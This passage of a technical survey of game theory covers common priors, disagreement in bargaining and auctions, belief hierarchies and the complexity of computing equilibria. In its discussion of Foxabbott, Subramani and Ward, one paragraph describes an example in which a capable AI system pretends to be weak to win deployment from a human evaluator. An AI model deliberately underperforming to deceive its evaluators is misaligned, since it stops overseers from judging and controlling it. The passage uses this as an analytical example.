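Beliefs that an analyst collects type by type will therefore almost always fail the exact test, if only because people round their answers. Measuring the size of the failure is more useful. The difference between cross-ratios of 9 and 8.7 could easily come from rounding, but the difference between 9 and 4 probably does not.

In some cases, any beliefs will pass the test. Suppose both firms know that at most one of them can have the low cost, because it depends on a patent. This removes the both-low cell, and the three remaining cells no longer form a loop, so a common prior can fit any beliefs the firms hold. Any beliefs also pass when only one player has private information and the players' types are the only unknowns.

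Lipman considers the players' actual beliefs only up to some finite level, such as what player 1 thinks player 2 thinks player 1 thinks. He shows that a model with a common prior can reproduce these beliefs, whichever finite level is chosen, provided the players' original priors give positive probability to the same states.

For his asset, the simplest such model has four equally likely states: low A, low B, high A and high B. The asset is worth 1 in the low states and 2 in the high ones. Player 1 can recognise high B but cannot tell the other three states apart. Player 2 can recognise low B but cannot tell the other three apart. If the state is low A, player 1 gives the lower value probability 2/3 and player 2 gives it 1/3, as before, but they now differ because they have different information.

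The models differ in what the players believe about each other. Player 1 now thinks the state could be low B, in which case player 2 would know that the asset was worth only 1. Lipman can move this discrepancy to as high a level of the players' beliefs about each other as he likes by adding more copies of each state, but he cannot remove it.

These results are compatible because Hellman and Samet treat the type space as common knowledge, whereas Lipman gives up common knowledge at very high levels. The cross-ratio test also treats the type space as common knowledge. It can show that a model has no common prior, but an analyst who interviewed two real traders could never establish from a finite number of questions that they lacked one, unless one trader ruled out something the other thought possible. Lipman warns, however, that people may behave very differently in two models whose beliefs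 agree up to a high level, so the choice between the models still matters.

### The dispute over assuming one

Harsanyi argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Differences in belief should therefore come only from differences in information, a view now known as the Harsanyi doctrine.

The doctrine is a strong assumption about the two firms. Suppose, as before, that firm 2 is unsure whether firm 1 believes their costs are related or independent, so that firm 1 has four types. This larger game has a common prior only if firm 2 treats firm 1's belief as evidence about whether the costs are related. Firm 2 must think the costs are related when firm 1 believes they are, and independent when firm 1 believes they are independent. If firm 2 thinks firm 1's belief has no bearing on the costs, there is no common prior.

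Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, defends the common prior assumption by contrasting probabilities with tastes. People can't sensibly ask an expert what their tastes should be, but they do ask experts for probabilities, and they criticise each other for wishful thinking. He also makes the practical argument that a common prior lets economists isolate the effects of information. He thinks the theory predicts too little without one.

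His example is a game in which the column player pays the row player the amount shown:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Middle** | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| **Bottom** | −2 | −9 | 9 |

The standard solution is top and left, with a payment of 1. If their priors differ, the players can instead avoid top and left entirely, each believing that they will outguess the other two times out of three. Each then expects to win 3 on average, even though one player's gain is always the other's loss. Aumann objects that this hides the conflict of interest the theory is supposed to analyse.

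The example shows that differing priors allow strange results. In *Almost Common Priors*, Hellman says that people often defend the common prior by claiming that differing priors allow almost anything. His earlier result on the distance between two priors is a partial answer, since players whose priors are close can knowingly disagree only a little. An analyst can still make definite predictions by specifying the priors beforehand instead of choosing them to fit the outcome.

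In 1976, Aumann conceded that the agreement theorem might count as evidence against equal priors, because people who respect each other's opinions do disagree about probabilities. He did not think the evidence was conclusive, since such people may suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning.

The economist Stephen Morris (1995) took up Aumann's comparison with tastes in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*. He surveys the arguments and asks why economists accept personal utility functions but not personal probabilities. Leonard Savage's standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty derives both separately for each person. Aumann had already acknowledged that the common prior was the only part of his model that did not follow from the Bayesian approach.

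Gul raises a more basic objection in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998), where he distinguishes two readings of Aumann's model. In the first, the states are only a notation for what the players believe now, about the world and about each other. The players then never had an earlier stage at which they held a prior, so it is meaningless to say that they shared one. In the second, the earlier stage is real, but Gul considers the approach "distinctively non-Bayesian" and the common prior hard to justify. Hellman adds that people receive different information from birth, so there was never a moment when everyone knew the same things.

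Aumann replied the same year. In Hanson's (2006) summary, he argued that common knowledge of rationality implies a common prior, because rational people with the same information should have the same beliefs. Morris and Gul reject this premise, so the argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who accepts only Savage's theory.

Bonanno and Nehring answer Gul more directly. They define the assumption using only current beliefs, without any earlier stage. For two players, a common prior amounts to having no commonly known disagreement about the probability of any event or the expected value of any quantity. Gul's example of the rain fails this condition because the two people value the asset differently. The answer works less well for three or more players, because the condition becomes the absence of a mutually attractive bet, and Bonanno and Nehring are unsure whether this has a natural meaning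 without an earlier stage.

Their answer shows that the assumption is meaningful, but not that it is true of any particular players. Whether it is true depends on where the players' beliefs came from. Two firms that work from the same industry data, and differ only because each has seen its own accounts, could reasonably share a prior. Long experience of the same market might also bring their priors together. But if each firm trusts its own forecasting model, knows that the other trusts a different one, and still doesn't change its mind, then their priors differ, and the analyst should solve the game using both priors.

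## Solving a game when the priors differ or are private

If two firms' priors differ but are common knowledge, the analyst can write down each type's belief and solve the usual equations. Private priors make the game harder to analyse because the analyst also has to model what each firm thinks the other believes.

### Open disagreement

The condition for a Bayes-Nash equilibrium uses only each type's own interim belief, so it stays the same when the priors differ. Liu (2026), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by Risk-Revising Players*, distinguishes two formulations of a game. The ex ante formulation starts from a common prior and derives everyone's beliefs from it. The interim formulation specifies the beliefs directly, whether or not one prior could produce them all. When the players' priors differ, the analyst needs the interim formulation. Kojevnikov and Song prove that equilibria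 exist in a wide range of such games.

In the earlier duopoly with differing priors, firm 1 gave a match between the two costs probability 3/4, firm 2 thought the costs were independent, and a low-cost firm 1 made 10.25 units. An analyst whose software only accepts a common prior can still find the equilibrium by rescaling the payoffs. Enter firm 2's prior for both firms, then multiply firm 1's profit by 1.5 wherever the costs match and by 0.5 wherever they differ. A low-cost firm 1 now maximises

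1/2 × 1.5 × (profit against a low-cost rival) + 1/2 × 0.5 × (profit against a high-cost rival)

The weights come to 3/4 and 1/4, which are firm 1's own beliefs. Rescaling works for any finite game in which the players' priors rule out the same combinations of types. The rescaled profits are no longer amounts of money, so they can be used only to find the strategies.

Liu uses a similar equivalence in the opposite direction. Risk-averse players who share a prior can behave like risk-neutral players with conflicting beliefs. So if an analyst infers the players' beliefs from their behaviour, an apparent difference in priors may be risk aversion instead.

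The firms' priors determine what they do, but those priors can't both be right about the result, so the analyst needs a distribution of their own to forecast it. A low-cost firm 1 making 10.25 units expects a profit of about 105, because it thinks its rival probably has a low cost too. An analyst who agrees with firm 2 that the costs are independent should forecast about 120.

### Two optimists and a shrinking pie

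Disagreement has larger effects in bargaining, where each side may be too confident to settle. Suppose two people can divide a pie of size 1 today. If they don't agree, the pie shrinks to 0.9 tomorrow, and a draw decides who makes a final offer. The pie is worthless after tomorrow, so the other person will accept any offer, and the winner of the draw takes all 0.9.

If each side gives itself a 60 percent chance of winning the draw, each expects 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 from waiting. These claims sum to 1.08, so no division of today's pie can satisfy both, and they wait. If each gives itself 55 percent, the claims are 0.495 each and sum to 0.99, so they settle today. Whoever makes today's offer gives the other 0.495 and keeps 0.505. With a common prior, the two chances would sum to 1 and the claims to 0.9, so they would always settle today.

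The players in this example know each other's beliefs. When both are 60 percent confident, neither treats the other's confidence as a reason to revise their own belief. Both prefer waiting to an equal split, although waiting destroys a tenth of the pie.

It is hard to say whether this outcome is inefficient. Economists would normally call it inefficient if another arrangement could raise every player's expected payoff, calculated under the prior before anyone learns anything. Dekel and Gul, in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, are wary of that standard because it assumes a prior that the players may never have had. For the pie, the analyst can at least report that the total falls from 1 to 0.9 and that each side expects to gain from the delay.

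Many authors have used this argument to explain why negotiations stall. An older theory of lawsuits, which Landes and Posner developed in the early 1970s, has the same two dates. The parties either settle at the first date or go to a costly trial at the second, and they go to trial if both are too optimistic about the judgment.

### Why lasting optimism can produce agreement

Yildiz, in *Bargaining without a Common Prior*, shows that the delay depends heavily on there being only two dates. Consider a version of the example with a third date, by which the pie has shrunk to 0.81, where each side still believes it has a 60 percent chance of being drawn on every date. If the two are still bargaining on the second date, they will wait for the third, just as before. On the first date, each expects only 0.6 × 0.81 = 0.486 from refusing. These claims sum to 0.972, which is less than the pie on the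 first date, so they settle at once.

With a fourth date they also settle at once. If they reached the second date, three dates would remain and they would settle there, with 51.4 percent of that day's pie going to the one who made the offer and 48.6 percent to the other. Being drawn to make the offer that day is therefore worth very little, so even if both sides are overconfident about the draw, their claims on the first date sum to only about 0.905, less than the whole pie.

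Yildiz turns this into a formula. Let S be the sum of the shares that the two sides expect at the start of a date, as fractions of that date's pie, and let S′ be the same sum for the following date. Let δ be the fraction of the pie that survives a delay, and let y be the two chances of being drawn added together, minus 1. A common prior makes y zero, and 60 percent each makes it 0.2. If δS′ is above 1, the players wait, and S = δS′. Otherwise they agree, and

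S = 1 + y(1 − δS′)

The quantity in brackets is what the person making the offer gains from being drawn. When the players expect a lot from the future, S′ is large and this gain is small, so even great optimism about being drawn cannot raise S by much.

If the draws are independent and the players stay optimistic for long enough, meaning that y does not fall below zero, they agree immediately. How long they must stay optimistic depends on δ. Suppose the pie shrinks by 10 percent from each date to the next and each side is certain that it will make every offer. With seven dates, they wait until the last, because each expects to get the whole pie then, and it will still be worth 0.53 of today's pie, which is more than half. With eight dates, the last pie is worth only 0.48 of today's, so they agree on the first date. If there is no final date and optimism never ends, they agree on any date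 they reach.

The two-date bargain stalls because both sides are very optimistic about one draw and have no later draw to be optimistic about. In Yildiz's model, a deadline is the same as a date after which neither side expects to make another offer. A related theorem in the same paper guarantees immediate agreement if y never falls too quickly. If the pie loses 10 percent each time, y may fall by up to 0.11 from one date to the next over a long enough period.

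The type of disagreement also matters. Suppose the players agree that the draw is fair, but one thinks the risk that talks will collapse after a refusal is 5 percent and the other thinks it is 20 percent. With two dates and no shrinkage, their claims are 0.475 and 0.40. Neither can claim more than half, so this kind of disagreement cannot cause a delay, and Yildiz proves the same for longer bargains. Optimism about an outside option can be more damaging. If each side is sure that it could walk away tomorrow with more than half the pie, the other's confidence doesn't lower what it expects, and they may never agree.

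Yildiz does not deny that optimism causes some real delays. The theorem assumes that nobody expects to change the other's mind. In another paper, Yildiz drops this assumption and finds that players have a new reason to wait, because a player who expects events to prove them right also expects the opponent to become more reasonable. The evidence on the simple two-date story is mixed at best. Farber and Bazerman, whose 1989 study Yildiz cites, concluded that optimism could not explain how often parties settled before arbitration.

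The theorem also requires the players' beliefs to be common knowledge. Yildiz gives an example, suggested by Eddie Dekel, in which player 1 is certain of making every offer. Player 2 may share this belief, or may be certain of making tomorrow's offer. With δ = 0.9, an optimistic player 2 expects to give player 1 0.9 of tomorrow's pie and keep 0.1, which is worth 0.09 today. If player 1 knew about this belief, player 1 would offer 0.09 and player 2 would accept. But a player 1 who is more than 91 percent sure that player 2 is not optimistic does better by demanding everything. An optimistic player 2 refuses, so agreement is delayed because player 2's belief is private.

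### A bidder who does not know the rival's prior

Private priors also complicate the first-price auction. Two bidders have values between 0 and 1. Bidder 1 believes that the rival's value has distribution function v², so high values are more likely than low ones. The rival believes that bidder 1's value has distribution function v^q, but bidder 1 does not know whether q is 1 or 2.

If bidder 1 knew q and the rival knew bidder 1's belief, multiplying the two distributions together would give a common prior, because each bidder's belief is the same whatever their own value. With only two bidders and independent values, the difficulty is that bidder 1 doesn't know what the rival believes.

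First suppose the rival bids as if everyone knew that both values had distribution v^q. The standard formula then gives a bid of qv/(q + 1), so a rival with q = 1 bids half their value and a rival with q = 2 bids two thirds of it.

The best bid for bidder 1 with a value of 1 depends on q. If q is certainly 1, the rival never bids more than 0.50. A bid of x below that wins when the rival's value is under 2x, which has probability 4x², so expected profit is 4x²(1 − x). This rises until x = 0.50, where bidder 1 is already sure of winning, so the best bid is 0.50. If q is certainly 2, a bid of x wins with probability (1.5x)², and the best bid is 2/3, or 0.667.

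If bidder 1 gives q = 2 a probability of 90 percent, a bid between 0.50 and 0.667 always beats a rival with q = 1 and sometimes beats a rival with q = 2. The expected profit is

(1 − x)(0.1 + 0.9 × 2.25x²)

which is highest at about 0.64. Repeating the calculation for other probabilities gives:

| Probability that q = 2 | Best bid with value 1 |
|---|---|
| **64 percent or less** | 0.50 |
| **70 percent** | 0.55 |
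| **80 percent** | 0.61 |
| **90 percent** | 0.64 |
| **100 percent** | 0.667 |

Bidder 1 therefore does not need to know the probability precisely if it is clearly below 64 percent. But a wrong guess at either extreme is expensive. Bidding 0.667 against a rival with q = 1 cuts the profit from 0.50 to 0.33, and bidding 0.50 against a rival with q = 2 cuts the expected profit from 0.33 to 0.28.

If bidder 1's value v is 0.75 or less, the best bid is 2v/3 whatever the rival's prior. Both kinds of rival bid a fixed fraction of their value. For low bids, changing that fraction multiplies bidder 1's chance of winning by a constant, which doesn't change the best bid. The rival's prior matters only when bidder 1 might bid more than the highest bid of a rival with q = 1.

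Each of these bids is a best response to an assumed rival, but they are not an equilibrium, because the rival's rule was not chosen in response to bidder 1's actual bids. Suppose the rival has q = 1, bidder 1 is sure of this, and the rival works out how bidder 1 will bid. Bidder 1 bids 2v/3 up to a value of 0.75 and exactly 0.50 for every value above that. A rival with value 0.8 who bids half of it, 0.40, wins with probability 0.6 and earns 0.24 on average. By bidding just over 0.50, the same rival wins every time and earns almost 0.30. Every rival with a value above 2/3 can earn more by bidding just over 0.50 than by bidding half its value.

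Bidder 1's bid of 0.50 now beats only rivals with values below 2/3, so it wins with probability 4/9. If bidder 1's value is 1, the expected profit is 0.22 instead of the 0.50 bidder 1 was counting on, so bidder 1 will want to bid higher too. Advice based on a fixed number of these rounds uses level-k reasoning.

The second round also introduced the assumption that the rival knew bidder 1 believed in v² and was sure that q was 1, since the rival couldn't otherwise predict bidder 1's bids. If the rival doesn't know these things, the analyst has to specify what the rival believes about them.

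### Putting the prior into the type

The general remedy is again to make the private prior part of the player's type. The duopoly is a good example because its equations are linear.

Suppose it is common knowledge that firm 1 gives firm 2 a 50 percent chance of having the low cost. Firm 2 gives firm 1 either a 50 or a 90 percent chance of having the low cost, and firm 1 does not know which. Firm 2 then has four types, one for each combination of cost and belief, while firm 1 still has two. Suppose it is also common knowledge that firm 1 thinks firm 2's four types are equally likely, whatever firm 1's own cost.

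Each type makes half of what is left after subtracting its own cost and the output it expects from its rival from 40. Let a be the output of a low-cost firm 1, so that a high-cost firm 1 makes a − 6. A firm 2 that gives firm 1 a 50 percent chance of low cost expects it to make a − 3, and a firm 2 that says 90 percent expects a − 0.6. Averaging the responses of firm 2's four types gives (25.8 − a)/2. Firm 1's best response at low cost is then

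a = (30 − (25.8 − a)/2)/2

so a = 11.4. The full equilibrium is:

| | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1** | 11.4 | 5.4 |
| **Firm 2, if it says 50 percent** | 10.8 | 4.8 |
| **Firm 2, if it says 90 percent** | 9.6 | 3.6 |

If everyone knew that firm 2 said 50 percent, both firms would make 11 and 5. But firm 1 suspects that firm 2 expects a low-cost rival and will therefore produce less, so firm 1 produces more. Firm 2 knows this, and so makes less than it would in the first case even when it does say 50 percent.

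This enlarged game has no common prior. Firm 1's beliefs are the same whatever its cost, while firm 2's odds that its rival has a low cost are either 1 or 9, depending on firm 2's type, so the cross-ratios differ. The solution did not require a common prior, so the same method works when priors are private, when they differ, or both.

The enlarged game still assumes common knowledge, now of firm 1's view that the four types are equally likely. If that assumption is doubtful, the analyst can add more types of firm 1, with different opinions about firm 2's beliefs, but must then specify what firm 2 thinks about those opinions. This process may never reach a model that everyone could be said to know.

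### A list of every possible type

Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir showed in 1985 that it can, at least in theory. They constructed the universal type space, which contains every belief the players could have about the facts and about each other. Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel published a simpler construction in 1993. *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Common Knowledge* (Oyama, 2015), a set of lecture slides, explains the simpler version.

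The construction starts from a set Θ of possible facts, such as the firms' costs. Write Δ(X) for the set of all probability distributions over a set X. A player's beliefs then come in layers:

- first order, in Δ(Θ): what the player thinks about the facts;
- second order, in Δ(Θ × Δ(Θ)): what the player thinks about the facts and the other player's first-order belief, taken together;
- third order: what the player thinks about the facts and the other's first- and second-order beliefs, and so on without end.

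The whole sequence is the player's belief hierarchy. Each later layer includes the facts again, alongside the other players' beliefs, because a player may think the two are connected. For example, a player may think that a rival with high costs is probably pessimistic.

The layers must be consistent with each other. If firm 1's first-order belief assigns probability 3/4 to a low-cost rival, its second-order belief must also assign 3/4 once we ignore the part about firm 2's beliefs. A hierarchy is coherent if this consistency holds at every level. Kolmogorov's extension theorem then lets us combine the infinitely many layers into one distribution over the facts and the other player's entire hierarchy.

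One gap remains, since a coherent player might still think that the other player's beliefs are incoherent. Brandenburger and Dekel close it by assuming that coherence is common knowledge. The hierarchies that remain form a set T* with the property

T* ≅ Δ(Θ × T*)

Each type in T* corresponds to exactly one belief about the facts and the other player's type, and every such belief corresponds to a type. Harsanyi needed this correspondence when he replaced the endless chain of expectations with types. In his model, the modeller assigned beliefs to the types, whereas a type in T* is itself a belief hierarchy.

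The duopoly with private beliefs uses only a tiny part of this space. A low-cost firm 1 knows its own cost and believes firm 2 has a 50 percent chance of low cost. It thinks firm 2 is equally likely to put the probability that firm 1 has low cost at 50 or 90 percent, and it is certain that firm 2 knows it holds these beliefs. Firm 1's two types assign positive probability only to firm 2's four types, and vice versa. The six types therefore form a closed group within T*, and an analyst can solve the game for them while ignoring the rest of T*.

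### Does assuming common knowledge cost anything?

Aumann wrote in 1987 that, whatever the model, "the model itself must be assumed common knowledge", because otherwise the analysis would be incoherent. The universal type space, T*, seems to make this assumption harmless. If firm 2 doesn't know firm 1's opinion of its beliefs, that uncertainty is part of another belief hierarchy, which T* already contains. Common knowledge of T* means only that the players know which beliefs are possible. It requires their beliefs to be coherent probabilities but doesn't otherwise restrict them.

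Dekel and Gul accept that arguments of this kind can justify a commonly known model, but point out that these arguments do not justify a prior over its states. A common prior on T* would be a further assumption and would have all the difficulties it had in smaller models.

The other problem is that almost nobody solves games on T*. It is far too large for ordinary calculations, and an equilibrium on it may not exist. In his 2018 talk on the misunderstanding of Harsanyi, Morris says that the universal type space removes the need for common knowledge assumptions, but that economists then "went straight back" to unrealistic ones by working with small type spaces. He wonders whether this was a bait and switch, in which readers accept the model because T* is fully general and economists then analyse a model that isn't.

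His example is independent types. In the textbook auction, each bidder's value is independent and uniform, so a bidder's belief about the rival does not depend on the bidder's own value and is therefore common knowledge. Besides restricting how values are distributed, assuming independence rules out any doubt about what the rival thinks, and so excludes the bidder who did not know whether q was 1 or 2.

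Bergemann and Morris (2005), in *Robust Mechanism Design*, make the same criticism of mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs the rules for auctions, votes and contracts. They argue that the literature treats too much of the environment as common knowledge among the players and the designer, and they study richer type spaces instead. The problem is especially serious in mechanism design because a designer may tune the rules to a belief that the players do not hold.

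A small type space can still be adequate. Bergemann, Morris and Veiel (2024) call an information structure simple if each player has finitely many types and no two types of the same player have the same first-order belief. They count two structures as close if, with high probability, there is approximate common knowledge that the players' interim beliefs are close in both. Every information structure has simple ones as close to it as you like, and close structures have similar equilibrium outcomes. So some small model will usually give outcomes similar to those of the original. But the theorem doesn't identify which one, and a model chosen because its types are independent and easy to handle may be far from the right one.

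Asking what the type space excludes is a more useful way to judge a finished analysis than counting its types. Even the enlarged duopoly allows firm 1 only one opinion about which belief firm 2 holds. If the model excludes a realistic doubt, the analyst should add types for it and see whether the outputs change.

### Stopping at a finite order

Real people do not hold infinite belief hierarchies, so another option is to stop after a few layers. In *Games of Incomplete Information Without Common Knowledge Priors*, Sákovics (2001) models boundedly rational players who base their choices on belief hierarchies of finite order. The priors in this model are not common knowledge, and the layers of belief may be inconsistent with one another.

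If a player's beliefs at different layers are independent of each other, Sákovics can keep Harsanyi's types and extend Bayes-Nash equilibrium to these finite hierarchies. He also extends rationalizability, which repeatedly removes actions that are not a best response to any belief about the remaining actions. He finds neither extension quite satisfactory and proposes a hybrid called mirage equilibrium. If the layers are correlated, the beliefs have to become part of the type, and he assumes that each player thinks the opponent's hierarchy is one layer shorter than their own.

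A player with three layers of belief has beliefs about the opponent's first two layers but not about a third. If the player assumes that the opponent has a shorter hierarchy, with only two layers, these beliefs are enough to describe the opponent completely. But if both players have three layers, both assumptions are wrong, and each player responds to a two-layer opponent when the actual opponent has three.

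Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, also use finite hierarchies, in games where the players may even disagree about the rules. They argue that without a common prior, ordinary equilibrium concepts can conflict with common knowledge of rationality and so recommend behaviour that makes little sense. In their example, a human checks whether an AI system reports its abilities honestly, and wants to deploy it only if it does. The human can see how capable the system is, but the system wrongly believes that the human cannot, and that the human wants to deploy it only if it is weak. The natural prediction is therefore that a highly capable system would pretend to be weak and the human would refuse to deploy it, but this is not an equilibrium of the game as either player understands it.

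Their solution starts at the bottom of the hierarchy. The analyst first finds what the most deeply nested imagined player would do, then the best response of the player who imagines them, and so on up to the real players. In the example, the analyst works out what the system does in the game it thinks it is playing, and then what the human does in response.

How much is lost by stopping early depends on the game. In the duopoly it is possible to calculate the effect of each layer. Raising the probability of a low cost from 50 to 90 percent lowers the expected cost by 4.8. If firm 1 changes its belief about firm 2's cost by this amount, it expects 2.4 more units from firm 2 and makes 1.2 fewer itself. If it changes only its belief about what firm 2 believes, it makes 0.6 more. Each further layer reverses the direction and halves the size:

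| Belief that changes | Effect on firm 1's output |
|---|---|
| **Firm 1's belief about firm 2's cost** | −1.2 |
| **What firm 1 thinks firm 2 believes about firm 1's cost** | +0.6 |
| **Third order** | −0.3 |
| **Fourth order** | +0.15 |

If every layer above the fourth changed by that much, their combined effect on the output would be at most 0.15. An analyst of this duopoly can safely stop at the third or fourth order.

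The halving comes from the duopoly's payoffs and may not occur in other games. In the auction, one more round of reasoning raised the bid of a rival with value 0.8 from 0.40 to just over 0.50, and more than halved bidder 1's expected profit from the bid chosen in the first round. Before relying on a finite hierarchy, it is worth solving the game again with one more layer and comparing the answers.

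## Finding an equilibrium and choosing among several

The duopoly and the two-bidder auctions were small enough to solve by hand, but adding types to represent private priors can soon make a game too large for that. A larger game may have no equilibrium, one that no known method can find in a reasonable time, or several equilibria with different actions.

### Finite games

A Bayesian game with finitely many players, types and actions has an equilibrium, whether or not the players share a prior. Selten's version of the game treats each type as a separate player and needs no common prior. It is an ordinary game with finitely many players and actions, and John Nash proved in 1950 that every such game has an equilibrium. Hellman and Levy (2017), in *Bayesian games with a continuum of states*, credit Harsanyi with the original theorem for Bayesian games.

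The equilibrium that Nash's theorem guarantees may be in *mixed strategies*, in which a type chooses its action at random with fixed probabilities. An equilibrium in *pure strategies*, without randomising, may not exist. Suppose two bidders in a first-price auction each value the object at either 0 or 1, independently and with equal probability, and must bid a multiple of 0.1. A bidder with value 0 bids 0. If a rival with value 1 would bid 0.1, the best reply for a bidder with value 1 is 0.2, which always wins. The best reply to 0.2 is 0.3, and so on up to 0.5. Against 0.5, bidding 0.6 earns 0.40, but bidding 0.1 earns 0.45 on average because it wins whenever the rival's value is 0. The best reply to 0.5 is therefore 0.1, which restarts the cycle, so no two bids are best replies to each other.

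This auction does have a mixed equilibrium. A bidder with value 1 bids 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5, with probabilities of about 5, 20, 13, 31 and 30 percent. Against a rival who does the same, each of these bids earns 0.46 on average, and any other bid earns less.

Analysts often settle for an *ε-approximate equilibrium*, in which no type can gain more than ε by changing its action. If both bidders bid 0.4 when their value is 1, each earns 0.45 but could earn 0.50 by bidding 0.5. These strategies are a 0.05-approximate equilibrium, and neither bidder has to randomise.

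### Infinitely many types

With infinitely many types, there may be no equilibrium even if the players share a prior. Hellman (2012), in *Common Priors and Uncommon Priors*, gives an example with two players and two actions, U and D. Each type is an infinite sequence of 1s and −1s, like the results of tossing a fair coin forever. A player's payoff depends on only one of the opponent's types, the one whose sequence is the player's own with the first entry removed.

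If the first entry is 1, the player wants to match the opponent, because U earns 1 against U and 0 against D, while D always earns 0.3. If it is −1, the player wants to choose the opposite action, because D earns 1 against U and 0 against D, while U always earns 0.7.

Suppose this game had an equilibrium. Two types whose sequences differ only in the first entry face the same opponent. One is indifferent between U and D only if the opponent plays U with probability 0.3, and the other only if that probability is 0.7, so at most one of them randomises. A type randomises only if its opponent does. Let m be the fraction of all types that randomise. Their opponents make up a fraction 2m of all types, because types come in pairs that share an opponent and at most one of each pair randomises. Since these opponents all randomise too, 2m cannot exceed m, so m is zero.

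Almost every type therefore plays U or D for certain, and changing any one entry in its sequence reverses its action. Changing two entries leaves the action the same, and so does swapping two entries. The Hewitt–Savage zero–one law then implies that the fraction of types playing U is either 0 or 1. But changing everyone's first entry would reverse every action, so the fraction must be one half. This contradiction shows that there is no equilibrium.

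The argument assumes that the types playing U have some total probability. Without that assumption, one can assign every type a best response, but nobody could write the strategies down explicitly or calculate the expected payoffs. Hellman therefore counts only *measurable* strategies, which avoid this problem. His game has no measurable ε-approximate equilibrium for any ε below 1/50, and small changes to the payoffs do not create one. A later article, *A game with no Bayesian approximate equilibria* (2014), uses his game to build another with no equilibrium even in non-measurable strategies.

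Friedenberg and Meier (2015), in an *Online Appendix*, adapt the example so that each type is certain of its opponent's type. The resulting game has finitely many actions but no measurable equilibrium on the universal type space, the list of every possible type. Their main paper, *The Context of the Game* (2017), has a more practical result. An equilibrium of a small model may not be part of any equilibrium of a larger model that adds types the players themselves rule out. This can happen even if the game is finite and the larger model is the universal type space.

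Hellman and Levy give a condition that guarantees a measurable equilibrium in models where each type thinks only countably many states possible. The states in these models divide into closed groups, like the six types in the duopoly with private beliefs, and it is always common knowledge which group contains the true state. If a measurable function can give every group its own label, the game has a measurable equilibrium, because the analyst can solve each group separately and combine the solutions. Such a function always exists if every group is finite. If no such function exists, there are beliefs and payoffs with the same groups for which the game has no measurable equilibrium. Hellman and Levy think models without such a function are rare in applications. Their condition also excludes Simon's model, where a common prior exists overall but not within any group.

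Kojevnikov and Song give a condition that suits continuous beliefs, such as the normal distributions in their earlier example. It requires a single distribution over the unknown facts and everyone's types, with all of these independent of each other, that gives positive probability to every event that some type considers possible. Any game with a finite or countable number of types satisfies this condition. Friedenberg and Meier's version of Hellman's example fails it because uncountably many types are each certain of a different opponent type, and no distribution can give all those opponent types positive probability. The condition also fails if both players see the same continuously distributed signal.

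Kojevnikov and Song's proof uses a substitute game in which this distribution is the common prior and payoffs are rescaled to preserve each player's incentives, as in the duopoly with differing priors. If payoffs vary continuously with actions, existing theorems guarantee that the substitute game has an equilibrium. Some types, with total probability zero, might not be playing a best response in it, so Kojevnikov and Song switch them to one. This does not affect anyone else, because every player assigns zero probability to meeting those types, and the result is an equilibrium of the original game.

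In a first-price auction, a bidder's payoff jumps when their bid passes the rival's, so it is not continuous. But if bids must be whole pence, there are only finitely many, and the payoff is automatically continuous. An auction with a realistic list of bids therefore has an equilibrium if it satisfies the condition, even when the bidders' priors differ.

### How hard an equilibrium is to find

Suppose two players each have 10 types and 3 actions. A pure strategy picks one action for each type, so each player has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 pure strategies, and there are about 3.5 billion strategy pairs. With 20 types, each player would have about 3.5 billion pure strategies.

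Checking a proposed equilibrium is much easier than finding one. If two players have 10 types each and every type has 3 actions, checking takes only 60 expected payoff calculations, one for each action of each type. Much of computational complexity theory is about this difference between checking a solution and finding one.

Computer scientists generally consider an algorithm fast if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The class *NP* contains yes-or-no questions for which a fast algorithm can check the evidence for a "yes". Whether a game has a pure equilibrium is one such question, since the equilibrium itself is the evidence. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast algorithm for it would provide fast algorithms for everything in NP, and *NP-complete* if it also belongs to NP. Nobody knows a fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most experts believe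 that none exists.

*New complexity results about Nash equilibria* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2008) shows that deciding whether a Bayesian game has a pure equilibrium is NP-complete, even for symmetric two-player games.

Every finite game has a mixed equilibrium, but finding one can be difficult. The relevant class, *PPAD*, contains search problems in which following a path from a known starting point always leads to a solution, although the path may be extremely long. The hardest problems in this class, called *PPAD-complete*, are as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions*, note that a fast algorithm for PPAD-complete problems would break assumptions used in cryptography.

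### The first-price auction

How hard it is to compute an equilibrium of a first-price auction depends on the prior. In all the results below, the number of possible bids is finite.

Differing priors make it easier to construct auctions whose equilibria are hard to compute. *On the Computation of Equilibria in Discrete First-Price Auctions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Hollender and colleagues, 2024) builds auctions that imitate logical circuits, so finding an equilibrium means solving the circuit. The bidder who represents the output of an "and" or a "not" must respond only to the bidders who represent its inputs. If priors can differ, the output bidder can believe that everyone except those input bidders values the object at 0.

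A common prior rules out this trick, but correlated values allow a similar one, in which only a few bidders have positive values at any one time. Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors*, use it to show that deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is still NP-hard. They left open how hard it is to find a mixed equilibrium. Chen, Chen and colleagues (October 2026), in *On the Complexity of Mixed Equilibria in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors*, settled this by showing that finding even an approximate one is PPAD-complete, and that this holds with only three possible bids.

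A bidder in these circuits may be the output of one component and an input to the next, and must not react to what happens further along the circuit. Small added auctions ensure this by copying one bidder's behaviour to another without changing the first bidder's incentives.

If values are independent and the prior is common, every bidder faces almost the same rivals, which makes a circuit much harder to build. Chen and Peng (2023), in *Complexity of Equilibria in First-Price Auctions under General Tie-Breaking Rules*, built one only by letting the seller choose special rules for ties between two or three bidders. For ties broken by the usual fair draw, they found an approximation scheme. For any fixed ε, its running time grows no faster than the fourth power of the number of bidders, but it may grow very quickly as ε shrinks.

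| Prior | Values | Problem | Difficulty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Differing** | Continuous | Find an approximate pure equilibrium | PPAD-complete | Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021 |
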